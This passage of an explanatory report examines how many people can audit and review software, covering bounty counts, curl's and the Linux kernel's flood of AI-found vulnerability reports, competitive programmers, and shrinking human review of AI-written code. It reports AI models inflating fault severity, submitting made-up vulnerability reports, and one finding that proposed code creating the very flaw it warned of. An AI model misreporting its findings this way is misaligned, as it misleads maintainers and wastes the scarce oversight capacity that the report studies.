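Most of these people watch for alerts, track what known attackers are doing, and clean up after break-ins. AI is changing these jobs first. SANS (2026), a training organisation that surveys security teams, found that where roles were changing, employers were cutting security analysts most, followed by threat intelligence analysts and incident responders. People can do these jobs well for decades without looking for an undiscovered fault in source code. If one security worker in a hundred audits code, there are 55,000 auditors, and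 if one in a thousand does, there are 5,500. We can't tell from the workforce total which figure is closer.

Certificates narrow the group, but not always to people who can find flaws by reading code. ISC2 has over 265,000 certified members, according to Coursera, or about 5% of the security workforce ISC2 estimates. Some fraction of those members hold the CSSLP, its certificate in secure software. The CSSLP exam is multiple choice and covers the whole process of making software, from requirements to disposal. Someone could pass it and still miss the password in the log file that most developers in the registration experiment overlooked.

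The OSWE certificate from OffSec, another training company, comes closer. Candidates have about two days to find vulnerabilities in web applications, often with access to the source code, and show that they can be exploited. OffSec doesn't regularly publish a count of OSWE holders. A count would be useful, but it would leave out good auditors who never took the exam, and it would be weak evidence of how many people can audit a kernel.

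### People who have been paid for finding something

A bug bounty is a reward that an organisation pays to an outsider for reporting a vulnerability. Everyone on a list of recipients has found at least one vulnerability that the organisation thought worth paying for, so these lists are better evidence of skill at finding flaws than job titles are.

Google paid 747 researchers in 2025 and 660 in 2024, according to heise online's *Google*. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* reports that Microsoft paid 562 in the year to June 2026. Microsoft (2025) gives a figure of 344 for the year before. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, has far more registered users, but anyone can register, so that total has the same problem as GitHub's count of accounts.

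| Count | People | Who is included | Who is missing | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISC2 workforce, 2024 | 5.5 million | People who spend a fair share of their time on security | Developers who audit code now and then | Probably contains most people in the other rows |
| ISC2 certified members | Over 265,000 | Holders of any ISC2 certificate | Auditors who never took an exam | Mostly part of the workforce figure |
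| Google bounties, 2025 | 747 | Outsiders with at least one paid report | Google's own security staff, and people who prefer other targets | Some also appear on Microsoft's list |
| Microsoft bounties, July 2025 to June 2026 | 562 | The same, for Microsoft | The same, for Microsoft | Some also appear on Google's list |

The bounty lists include people who don't read source code. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* reports that Google paid over $3.7 million for Chrome and over $3.5 million for cloud services. Anyone can read most of Chrome's code, but outsiders can't read the private code behind a cloud service, so they usually have to experiment with the running service, which takes a different skill.

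Contests for auditing smart contracts are closer to a pure test of reading code. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money by fixed rules, and its owners often can't easily correct it once it is running. Before launch, a company may publish the code and divide a pool of prize money among the people who report valid faults. The organisers rank auditors by their winnings, which favours people who enter often. Many of those people have only ever audited smart contracts, so they would have as much to learn about a kernel as anyone else.

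Specialist audit firms employ another group. A security engineer from one of them, Trail of Bits, spent a week on curl in June 2026 in some form of cooperation with OpenAI and came up with 22 issues. The project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 12 June 2026. A guess of 100 such firms worldwide, with a guessed 20 auditors each, gives 2,000 people, some of whom also enter contests and collect bounties in their spare time.

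### What a few large payouts can show

Google paid researchers an average of about $23,000 each in 2025, but SecurityWeek reports single rewards of $250,000 for the most serious kind of attack on Chrome, about eleven times that average.

Google offers large rewards for finding these flaws, and anyone may look for them, but hardly anyone collects one. This suggests that the top group of auditors is small. If thousands of people could find such a flaw in a few weeks, more of them presumably would.

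The people at the top of a ranking by earnings are good auditors, but those below them are not necessarily worse, because earnings also depend on time and motive. Suppose two auditors each find one fault per 100 hours of work. One hunts for bounties full time, 2,000 hours a year, and finds 20 faults. The other has a job, hunts for 100 hours a year and finds one, and so looks twenty times worse on a list of payouts. Bounty programmes also generally pay only the first person to report a fault, which rewards speed. An excellent auditor with a good salary may never enter.

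Microsoft's figures show that a list of bounty earners can change quickly for reasons unrelated to skill. The number of people it paid rose by 63% in a year, but the total paid rose by only 18%, so the average per person fell from about $49,000 to $36,000. Part of the growth came from a policy of paying for faults in software that Microsoft uses but didn't write. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* says this policy led to more than 300 extra reports and over $800,000 in awards, or roughly $2,700 per report. The average across all eligible reports was about $7,900. eSecurity Planet describes a dramatic rise in AI-driven reports in the second half of the year. Someone who earned a bounty in 2026 may be good at running an AI tool but unable to find the same fault without it.

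The counts from before that surge are a better guide to how many people have the skill themselves. Google and Microsoft paid about 1,000 people between them in 2024 and the year to mid-2025, including anyone who appears on both lists. Suppose half of them are distinct people who find faults by reading code, and that for each of these there are between 5 and 20 equally able people elsewhere, in audit firms, contests, companies' own security teams and governments:

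```
1,000 × 1/2 = 500
500 × 5     = 2,500
500 × 20    = 10,000
```

Biologists have a method for estimating how many animals they haven't caught, called capture–recapture, which offers a rough check. If 50 of Microsoft's 344 researchers were also on Google's list, Google would have caught about 15% of Microsoft's. If it had caught the same share of all bounty hunters, its 660 would imply a total of about 4,500:

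```
total = 660 × 344 / number on both lists
      = 660 × 344 / 50  = about 4,500
      = 660 × 344 / 100 = about 2,300
```

The overlap can't be calculated from the two companies' totals, so 50 and 100 are only examples. The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. Windows specialists may never look at Chrome, which would reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high. Full-time hunters probably try both companies, which would make it too low. The estimate covers all bounty hunters, including those who never read source code. Like the other calculation, this one gives a figure in the low thousands, but both contain guesses, so their agreement isn't strong evidence.

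### AI now finds flaws faster than people can check them

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to its model Mythos so they can look for vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May, some maintainers had asked the company to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

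By 2 November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Its public ledger listed 7,349 of them, which Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down using an analysis by the security firm VulnCheck:

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
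| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

On these figures, maintainers had fixed only about 4% of the unique findings they received. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this a "staggering failure" and notes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November.

The true number of fixes is certainly higher. VulnCheck has traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally, in bulk. *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a later tally of 629 confirmed patches out of 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix faults in their own products,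 and that these fixes don't appear in the ledger. But even 629 is only 12% of 5,087, so VulnCheck's main point still holds.

Most candidates haven't reached a maintainer, because a person has to check them first. In October, Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Outside reviewers had checked 5,008 candidates by 26 August and 6,376 by 2 November, according to the dashboard figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). That is about 20 a day. Over roughly the same period, the models added almost 12,000 new candidates, more than eight times as many as the reviewers checked.

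```
backlog:  37,966 − 6,376 = 31,590
at 20 a day:  31,590 / 20 = about 1,580 days, or more than four years
```

That assumes the models find nothing more. Security auditors presumably do this checking, so some of the world's few thousand now spend their days judging an AI system's findings instead of looking for flaws themselves.

### A year at curl

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over networks, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes about the project's security work in unusual detail.

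Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) says that in September 2025 curl's security team consisted of seven experienced maintainers, who received three or four reports a week. Someone usually replied within an hour. Assessing a report took from hours to several days and usually involved more than one of the maintainers. Only a small fraction of the reports described a real vulnerability.

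Many reports at that time were made up by AI. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examines one that cited a nonexistent function and described a crash that never happened. The curl team had to spend time finding this out. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying bounties and left HackerOne.

Then the reports became better and more frequent. By late May, when the project was using HackerOne again, Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026) put the rate at more than one a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. For each report, someone had to verify the claim, decide how much it mattered, write a patch, work out when the fault had entered the code, write a public explanation, and correspond with the reporter. Stenberg was spending almost every working day on this, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

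The curl team responded by accepting no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August, as Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The team had feared a flood of reports when it reopened, but Stenberg (2026) writes that only seven arrived in the first week, one of which was a real, low-severity vulnerability.

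The avalanche came in October:

| Period | Reports to curl |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3 to 4 a week |
| Late May 2026 | More than 1 a day |
| July 2026 | Closed |
| First week of August 2026 | 7 |
| Around 20 October 2026 | About 10 a day |
| 5 November 2026 | 45 in one email |

The October figure comes from Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 24 October 2026. According to his slides, each report takes hours to days of work. If the average is only four hours, three or four reports a week would take the team about 14 hours. Ten reports a day, seven days a week, would take 280 hours, which is a full 40-hour week for all seven members of the 2025 team, with no time left to develop curl.

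On 26 October, curl began handling reports of low and medium severity in public, keeping only the more serious ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help assess the public reports, and concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the flaws. The total amount of work stays the same. He describes all the key maintainers as overloaded and calls the policy a "survival strategy".

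### The kernel's security list

The Linux kernel project has had the same experience with its private mailing list for vulnerability reports, whose members help the relevant maintainers understand and fix each one. Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer on the list, wrote in an LWN comment in spring 2026 that reports had risen from two or three a week to about ten a week in 2025, and then to between five and ten a day in early 2026. He said the 2025 increase came from worthless AI reports, but by early 2026 most reports were correct, and the list had to bring in more maintainers to deal with them.

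Tarreau also noticed that different people were now reporting the same bug, which had hardly ever happened before. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) likewise reports that separate finders increasingly discover the same vulnerability. For faults it reports from January 2027, Anthropic will cut the time it gives maintainers before publication from 90 days to 30 for serious faults and 45 for others, since a fault that one model can find may not stay secret for three months. The company accepts that this may put more pressure on maintainers, and says it will send a suggested fix with its reports where possible. The shorter deadlines don't apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed.

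### Is finding flaws still the scarce skill?

When a good auditor needed weeks to find a vulnerability, two people seldom found the same one at the same time. The rise in duplicates suggests that finding many kinds of vulnerability no longer takes rare skill. By October 2026, curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, and according to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026), all of them involved AI to some extent.

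Judging the reports is harder to hand over. The 45 that reached curl on 5 November came from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends its findings straight to maintainers who ask for them, without a human check. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
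| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities. Of these, 41 (91%) were real problems, but only five (11%) were vulnerabilities. The team had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the second figure. The gap between these figures may help explain why maintainers complain about Anthropic's candidates even though Anthropic states that 94.2% of the checked ones are valid. However, those candidates had human reviewers, and the ones sent to curl didn't.

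The models also tend to overstate how serious faults are. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the severity ratings that Anthropic's model Claude and the maintainers gave to the same findings in the ledger. Claude rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Stenberg notes that human reporters are also bad at rating severity. Rating a fault requires knowing how people use the program, and many of the faults that AI tools find in curl involve combinations of options that nobody is likely to choose.

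The finding that was completely wrong recommended replacing correct code in curl with a version that would have created the vulnerability the report warned about. The only protection was someone who understood the code well enough to reject the change.

Fixing a bug seems to be less of an obstacle than judging whether it is real, at least in curl. According to Stenberg's slides, the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the bug. Some of the scanner's suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the reported bugs were still pending two weeks later. In larger or older programs, a fix can take much longer because it may break something that other software relies on.

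Almost everything that AI tools have found in curl is minor, and nobody knows how many serious flaws both people and models still miss, so it would be too strong to conclude that finding flaws is now easy. But the models do sometimes find serious ones. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a significant flaw that made the project bring its October release forward. The report of that flaw presumably involved AI, as all the recent ones did.

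An outside auditor can't easily stand in for the people who judge these reports, just as one kernel expert can't easily replace another. The auditor would first have to learn how the program works and what its developers promise users. Anthropic's tally covers 680 projects. If each project has three people who know its code that well, about 2,000 people have to judge those reports, and each person can help with only one or two projects.

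## How many top-rated competitive programmers are there, and could they review real software?

About 700 active users of Codeforces, a leading website for programming contests, had a grandmaster's rating in March 2024. They could probably check a short, difficult algorithm better than almost anyone. But nobody seems to have tested whether they could review a large program, and contests give no practice in finding many of the faults that reviewers of real software miss.

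In a programming contest, everyone has a few hours to write programs that solve the same problems. Each problem specifies exactly what input a program will receive, what it must print and how long it may take. An automatic judge runs every submission on test cases that contestants can't see, and accepts it only if it passes.

### How Codeforces calculates a rating

A rating is a number computed from contest results that predicts how often one competitor beats another. Codeforces' founder, posting as MikeMirzayanov, described the site's system as very close to Elo, which chess players use. The chance that contestant A finishes above contestant B depends only on the difference between their ratings, R_A and R_B:

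```
chance that A finishes above B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))
```

If A has a rating of 2400 and B has 2000, the formula gives:

```
1 / (1 + 10^((2000 − 2400) / 400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.1) = 91%
```

Against someone with a rating of 3000, A would have only a 3% chance.

After a contest, Codeforces compares each contestant's place with the place predicted from the ratings. The predicted place is one plus the sum of the chances that each other contestant finishes higher. Suppose a third contestant, C, has the same rating as B, 2000. A's predicted place is 1 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 1.18, and B's is 1 + 0.91 + 0.5 = 2.41. A's rating hardly changes if A wins, but if B wins, B's rating rises and A's falls.

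Ratings therefore compare contestants with each other, not with a fixed standard. If everyone on the site improved by the same amount, their ratings would not change. The same method works for software. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI calculated the rating that best explained its models' places among human contestants.

### How many people hold the top titles?

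Codeforces awards the title of grandmaster at 2400, international grandmaster at 2600 and legendary grandmaster at 3000. (Gennady Korotkevich and Lingyu Jiang have both passed 4000, where the site replaces the title with the contestant's own username.)

A count by a Codeforces user, 123gjweq2 (2024), in *2024 Codeforces Rating Distribution + rating percentiles*, covers 89,352 people who had entered at least six contests and had competed in the previous six months. A rating of 2400 was at the 99.2nd percentile, so about 0.8% of these people were grandmasters or better:

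| Title | Minimum rating | Active users at or above it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 2400 | About 715 | 0.8% |
| International grandmaster | 2600 | About 320 | 0.4% |
| Legendary grandmaster | 3000 | About 63 | 0.07% |

The middle row is an estimate, because 123gjweq2 gives no percentile for 2600. It assumes that the number of people falls at a steady rate between 2400 and 3000, which works out to about a third fewer people with every 100 points.

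Grandmasters are a smaller share of everyone who has tried the site than of active users. Codeforces had about 1.7 million registered accounts in 2024, or roughly 2,400 for each active grandmaster. *CodeElo* (2025), a benchmark for AI models, gives percentiles for all human participants in November 2024. Among them, a rating of 1678 reached the 93rd percentile, whereas an active user needed about 1900 to reach the 94th.

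The count of 715 leaves out former grandmasters. Someone who reached 2400 as a student, took a job and stopped competing would drop out of the count after six months, although they could probably still read an algorithm well. The count also leaves out people who compete only on other sites, such as Japan's AtCoder.

### Student contests

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams of three. In the 2026 season, 60,948 students from 3,148 institutions in 103 countries took part. There were 35,480 teams with more than 106,000 places between them, so many students must have competed on more than one team. At most 140 teams can reach the world final, which is 420 students, or 0.7% of those who entered.

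The number of finalists depends on the rules as well as on skill. Each university can send only one team, so the second-best team at a very strong university can't compete, even if it would have beaten most of the finalists. Nobody can compete in more than two finals, so if every final had 420 places, the 4,200 places over ten years would go to between 2,100 and 4,200 people. That range may be a better guide than the Codeforces count to how many people have ever reached roughly this level, though many people must be in both groups.

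School students compete in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) reports that nearly 400 contestants from over 90 countries and regions took part in August. About one in twelve contestants wins a gold medal, according to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), so there are about 33 gold medallists a year.

### Why use contests to measure skill?

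Contest results are much easier to compare than job titles because they are public and everyone faces the same problems. Results from supervised finals are also hard to fake. At the ICPC final, for example, contestants must prove their identity, work on the organisers' computers and leave their own devices outside.

Online ratings are less secure, because a contestant at home can submit a program that an AI model wrote. This probably had little effect on grandmaster ratings in March 2024, when models were still far below that level, but a count made today would be harder to trust.

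### What contest programs leave out

Suppose a contest problem asks for the sum of up to 200,000 numbers, each no larger than a billion. A contestant writes this in Java:

```
int total = 0;
for (int x : numbers) total += x;
System.out.println(total);
```

An `int` in Java can't hold a value above 2,147,483,647. If the input is three numbers of one billion each, the total wraps around and the program prints −1,294,967,296. A reader can find the fault from just the problem statement and these three lines, and experienced contestants look for it almost automatically.

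Real software contains such faults too. A search routine in Java's standard library had a similar overflow for about nine years before someone reported it in 2006. Top contestants might well have noticed it, because the routine was short and everybody agreed on what it should do.

Much of a kernel is very different from a contest program. A contest program normally runs in a single thread, so the race condition in the withdrawal function could not occur. It also finishes within seconds, and the operating system then takes back all its memory, so contestants seldom release any themselves. They therefore get little practice in spotting code that uses memory after releasing it, a fault that Chromium OS reviewers usually missed.

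Contests may even teach the bad habit of trusting input. The input to a contest program often begins with the number of items that follow, and the problem guarantees that this number is correct, so checking it would waste time. OpenSSL's Heartbleed vulnerability existed because the code did not check a length sent by another computer.

Real projects also rarely have a specification as exact as a contest problem's. A contestant could have confirmed most of the bugs that Anthropic's scanner reported to curl in November, but would have needed to know what the curl project promises its users to tell which were vulnerabilities.

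The penalty for a mistake in a contest is also small. At the ICPC, a rejected submission adds 20 minutes to the team's time if the team later solves the problem. The judge tells the team whether the program crashed, took too long or gave a wrong answer, and the team can try again. A reviewer who approves a faulty patch gets no such message and may not learn of the fault for years.

### Reading a rival's code

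Codeforces has one activity that resembles code review. In an ordinary round, a contestant can lock their solution to a problem, giving up the right to change it, and then read other people's solutions to the same problem. If they see a fault, they can submit an input that should make the program fail, which Codeforces calls a hack. To hack the program above, a contestant would submit three numbers, each equal to one billion.

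Under the traditional scoring, a successful hack earns 100 points and a failed one costs 50. If *p* is the chance of success, an attempt is worth making on average when:

```
100p − 50(1 − p) > 0,   so   p > 1/3
```

Contestants should therefore attempt even quite doubtful hacks, which is practical because the judge checks each one within seconds. A kernel maintainer, by contrast, may need hours to disprove a false warning from an AI reviewer. The difference arises mainly because contest problems are specified exactly, so once someone supplies an input, a computer can work out whether the program's answer is right.

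Like reviewers, hackers have to read a stranger's code quickly without a list of things to look for. But hackers have just written their own solution to the same problem, an advantage that reviewers of, say, a kernel patch usually lack.

It would be useful to know whether grandmasters are much better at hacking than average contestants. Codeforces standings list each contestant's successful and failed hacks, but there don't seem to be any published success rates by rating. Such rates could also mislead, because a contestant who read ten faulty programs, hacked one and missed the bugs in the other nine would have a perfect success rate.

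A better measure would be a contestant's successful hacks as a share of the faulty programs they read. The final tests show which programs were faulty, so Codeforces could calculate this if it kept records of who opened which solution. This would be a far larger test of fault-finding than the experiments with about 150 developers each, but it would cover only contest code.

### Do good contestants make good engineers?

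The well-known claim that contest winners perform worse at work comes from a talk by Peter Norvig, then a director of research at Google. According to *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017), a team at Google had built a machine learning model in the mid-2000s to predict which employees would do well, and the model gave taking part in programming contests a negative score. Norvig suggested that winners were used to producing solutions fast, while the job rewarded people who went slowly and made sure things were right.

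Norvig later said that the correlation appeared in a small initial data set and went away once Google had gathered more data, though the explanation for it sounds plausible, particularly for code review.

Even a lasting correlation among employees wouldn't have shown that contestants in general are worse engineers. *Berksons paradox* (2015) explains why with the example of a university that gives applicants two scores from 0 to 100, one for contests and one for job performance, and accepts those whose scores total at least 150. Suppose the two scores are unrelated among applicants and spread evenly. An applicant with a contest score of 60 needs a job score of at least 90, so accepted students with that contest score average 95 on the job. Those with a contest score of 100 need a job score of only 50, so they average 75.

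The correlation between contest and job scores is zero among applicants but −0.5 among accepted students. Google also selects people who are strong in some way, so a similar pattern could easily appear among its employees. Those who hadn't won contests must have impressed the interviewers with something else.

This leaves hardly any evidence in either direction. Job performance, like a job grade, also depends on much more than finding faults.

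### Medallists as judges of AI programs

Olympiad medallists have already judged language models' solutions to contest problems, for *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025). Medallists are a natural choice because they know the techniques and have made many of the same mistakes.

Developers can still use the benchmark without any medallists. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* scored a model by having it attempt each problem eight times and running the benchmark's tests on the results. A medallist can explain why a program failed, or notice a faulty program that the tests let through, but the tests are enough to tell whether most programs are correct. Researchers could measure how well medallists review code by hiding the test results and asking them to pick out the faulty programs. The researchers would need a different experiment to learn whether the same people could review a change to a database.

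### AI now beats the best contestants

OpenAI's system reached only the 49th percentile at the 2024 IOI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). A year later, only five of the 330 human contestants finished above it. Since then, AI systems have outscored the top humans at three leading contests:

| Contest | AI system | AI result | Best human result |
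|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC World Finals, 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 problems |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals, algorithm division, July 2026 | OpenAI | 8,300 points, all 5 problems | 4,300 points |
| IOI, August 2026 | Nvidia | 535.4 of 600 points | 498.27 points |

The AtCoder final brings together 12 of the world's best competitors in each of two divisions. Programs in the algorithm division must give exact answers, while contestants in the heuristic division find the best answer they can to a problem too large to solve perfectly. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI won both divisions in 2026. A year earlier, it had finished second in the heuristic division, and its models weren't good enough to enter the algorithm division. According to the article, the 2026 final was probably the last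 time humans had a realistic chance of winning.

The IOI result comes from *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026). The system had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the human contestants.

These systems depend heavily on repeated attempts. At the 2025 ICPC, OpenAI's experimental model needed nine submissions to solve the hardest problem. OpenAI's system at AtCoder made several unsuccessful attempts at two problems in the first two hours. Ginsburg reports that training raised a small model's score on the 2025 IOI problems from 130 to 291, and that repeatedly generating, evaluating and refining solutions raised it to 468. So about half of the improvement came from that repeated process.

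In a contest, the judge rejects wrong submissions. But when an AI system writes a new algorithm for a compiler, there may be no complete set of tests, so someone has to recognise when a plausible program is wrong.

### Could contestants check algorithms they couldn't have found?

Top-rated competitive programmers could sometimes review real software. After a contest, competitors routinely study explanations of the problems they failed to solve, and many can follow a solution they would never have found. But those explanations come from people who know the solution is correct. Checking an AI system's explanation is harder, because the reader has to consider at each step that it might be wrong.

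A problem that is hard for an AI system isn't always hard for people. No human finalist at AtCoder solved problem C in seven hours, while OpenAI's system solved it in about an hour. Problem D took the system about three hours, yet at least one human solved it. A top contestant might therefore find it easy to check some algorithms that were very hard for an AI system.

Contestants also know a good way to check a fast algorithm without fully understanding it. They write a slow, simple program that tries every possibility, run both programs on thousands of small random inputs, and look for a case where the answers differ. Suppose an AI system writes a program that finds the shortest delivery route. The slow program can try all 720 orders of six stops, but 20 stops have more than two quintillion orders, which is too many to try.

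This method can miss faults that appear only when the input is large. If the random test numbers are all below 100, for example, a few thousand small tests would never overflow the `int` in the earlier program. A contestant who also reads the code would have a good chance of noticing the fault.

Some AI-written algorithms need less expert checking. An agent built by the Japanese company Sakana AI won an AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people, using an algorithm that did better than the one the problem setters had in mind. Nobody had to understand the algorithm to see that it won, because the contest scored the answers. A delivery company can likewise measure the length of a proposed route without understanding the program that produced it. It needs an expert only to confirm that no shorter route exists, or that the program will never fail on new addresses.

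The several thousand current and former top contestants could help most with the self-contained algorithms inside compilers, databases and standard libraries, but they would still need help from someone who knows the surrounding program. For example, a grandmaster might confirm that a new sorting routine always works as long as no other thread changes the list while it runs, but only someone familiar with the rest of the code could tell whether another thread ever does.

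## What happens to human review as AI writes more of the code?

People review a smaller share of the code, and they write fewer comments for each line they review. At one company where AI came to write about 90% of changes, the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Mistakes that show up quickly didn't become more common there, but the study couldn't measure the ones that take years to surface.

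The shift has gone furthest at the companies that build the AI systems. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Bodkin and colleagues give slightly older figures of 80% at OpenAI, from an interview with Greg Brockman, and 75% of new code at Google, from a speech by Sundar Pichai.

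The median engineer in the survey by Dorner and colleagues spent three hours a week on review in 2024. Reading 45 times as much code at the same speed would take 135 hours a week. Some of the extra code is probably quicker to read because it is wordier than what a person would have written, but no engineer could read fast enough to make up the difference.

The labs don't publish how much of this code a person reads. Pichai said that engineers approve Google's AI-written code, but approval could mean anything from a careful reading to a click. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, who in July placed Anthropic at a stage of AI adoption where automatic reviewers check the code and people manage only the exceptions.

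### Too few hours or too few experts?

A review team may lack the time to check changes its members could judge, or it may have nobody available who could judge them. A company that lacks time can move developers from writing to reviewing, or let software do the routine checks. Neither helps much with a change to the Linux kernel's memory management that only a handful of people understand.

A shortage of review hours can also use up the experts' time. Suppose a project needs 5 hours of specialist review and 15 hours of routine review a week, and its two specialists each have 10 hours a week to do it. They can do all of it. If the number of changes triples, specialist review takes 15 hours and routine review takes 45, so the specialists can keep up only if others do most of the routine review. If the number of changes grows fivefold, specialist review alone takes 25 hours. The specialists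 have only 20, and adding ordinary reviewers can't make up the difference.

### A company that told its engineers to double their output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to merge twice as many pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools, so the researchers regard the company as close to a best case for what the tools can do.

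Developers chose for themselves when to start using AI, and the early adopters were already unusually productive. The researchers therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while such colleagues go from 20 to 22, the estimated effect is:

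```
(26 / 20) / (22 / 20) = 1.30 / 1.10 = 1.18, or 18%
```

In the researchers' preferred model, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and was about 46% higher at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. Some other methods gave smaller estimates. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month, but the researchers couldn't determine how much of the remaining increase came from AI.

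The researchers also had most employees' job titles, so they could estimate the effect of adopting AI at each grade:

| Grade | Developers | Increase in pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Individual contributor | 163 | 27% |
| Senior | 110 | 42% |
| Staff | 55 | 39% |
| Principal | 16 | 38% |
| Management | 42 | 86% |

These estimates come from a simpler model than the 12% and 46%. The differences between the four engineering grades could easily be due to chance. The grades describe the people who wrote the pull requests, and the study doesn't report how much reviewing each grade did. But if senior engineers did much of the reviewing, as they do at many companies, they were also adding pull requests to the queue they were best able to shorten.

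The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Human review coverage fell from 89% to 68%, and the share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total grew so much, the percentages are easier to understand as counts. For every 100 pull requests before the surge, there were about 310 afterwards:

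| What happened to the pull request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers as a group commented on more pull requests than before, but each reviewer commented on about as many, with the median staying at about three a month. Silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled, and the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose ninefold.

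A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read the code closely and found nothing wrong, or an AI reviewer may already have pointed out the small problems. AI reviewers checked about 84% of pull requests by the end of the study, up from 19%. The company also began to approve some changes automatically.

Pull requests that did get written comments took longer. Before the surge, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from the first saved change to the end of the review. That threshold rose to 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. He and his colleagues conclude that the company kept up by sending fewer changes through this kind of review, rather than by reviewing faster.

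All of this shows that reviewers are short of time. AI-written pull requests did take about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than similar-sized ones by the same author in the same month. They may have been harder to judge, but busy reviewers would also explain the delay, and the AI-written pull requests didn't go through more rounds of revision.

### Did more faults get through?

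He and colleagues found no sign that they did. One rough measure of mistakes is the number of reverts, changes that undo an earlier change. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times the earlier level, but pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times, so reverts became a slightly smaller share of the total.

The researchers also checked how often authors had to fix something soon after merging a change. Within seven days of merging an AI-written pull request, authors opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often than after other pull requests. They also opened pull requests for new features 4.8 points more often, which bad code wouldn't cause. The authors were busier, so the extra fixes don't show that the AI-written code was worse. The researchers directly estimated the difference between the two increases at 0.3 points, which could easily be chance, and the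 result for 14 days was similar.

This is evidence that the drop in human review didn't cause a sudden fall in quality. If the changes that nobody had read were full of obvious faults, the company would have undone or repaired many of them within days. The result also fits the earlier experiments, in which most developers missed a password in a log file or an unchecked number when nobody had told them to look for security problems. If ordinary review catches few serious faults, cutting it back won't let many more through. The AI reviewers may also have caught some.

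But the measures are much better at detecting faults that show up quickly. Heartbleed stayed in released versions of OpenSSL for about two years before anyone reported it. Suppose AI use added 10 faults like that to every 1,000 pull requests, and that they came to light evenly over two years:

```
share found within 7 days:   7 / 730 = about 1%
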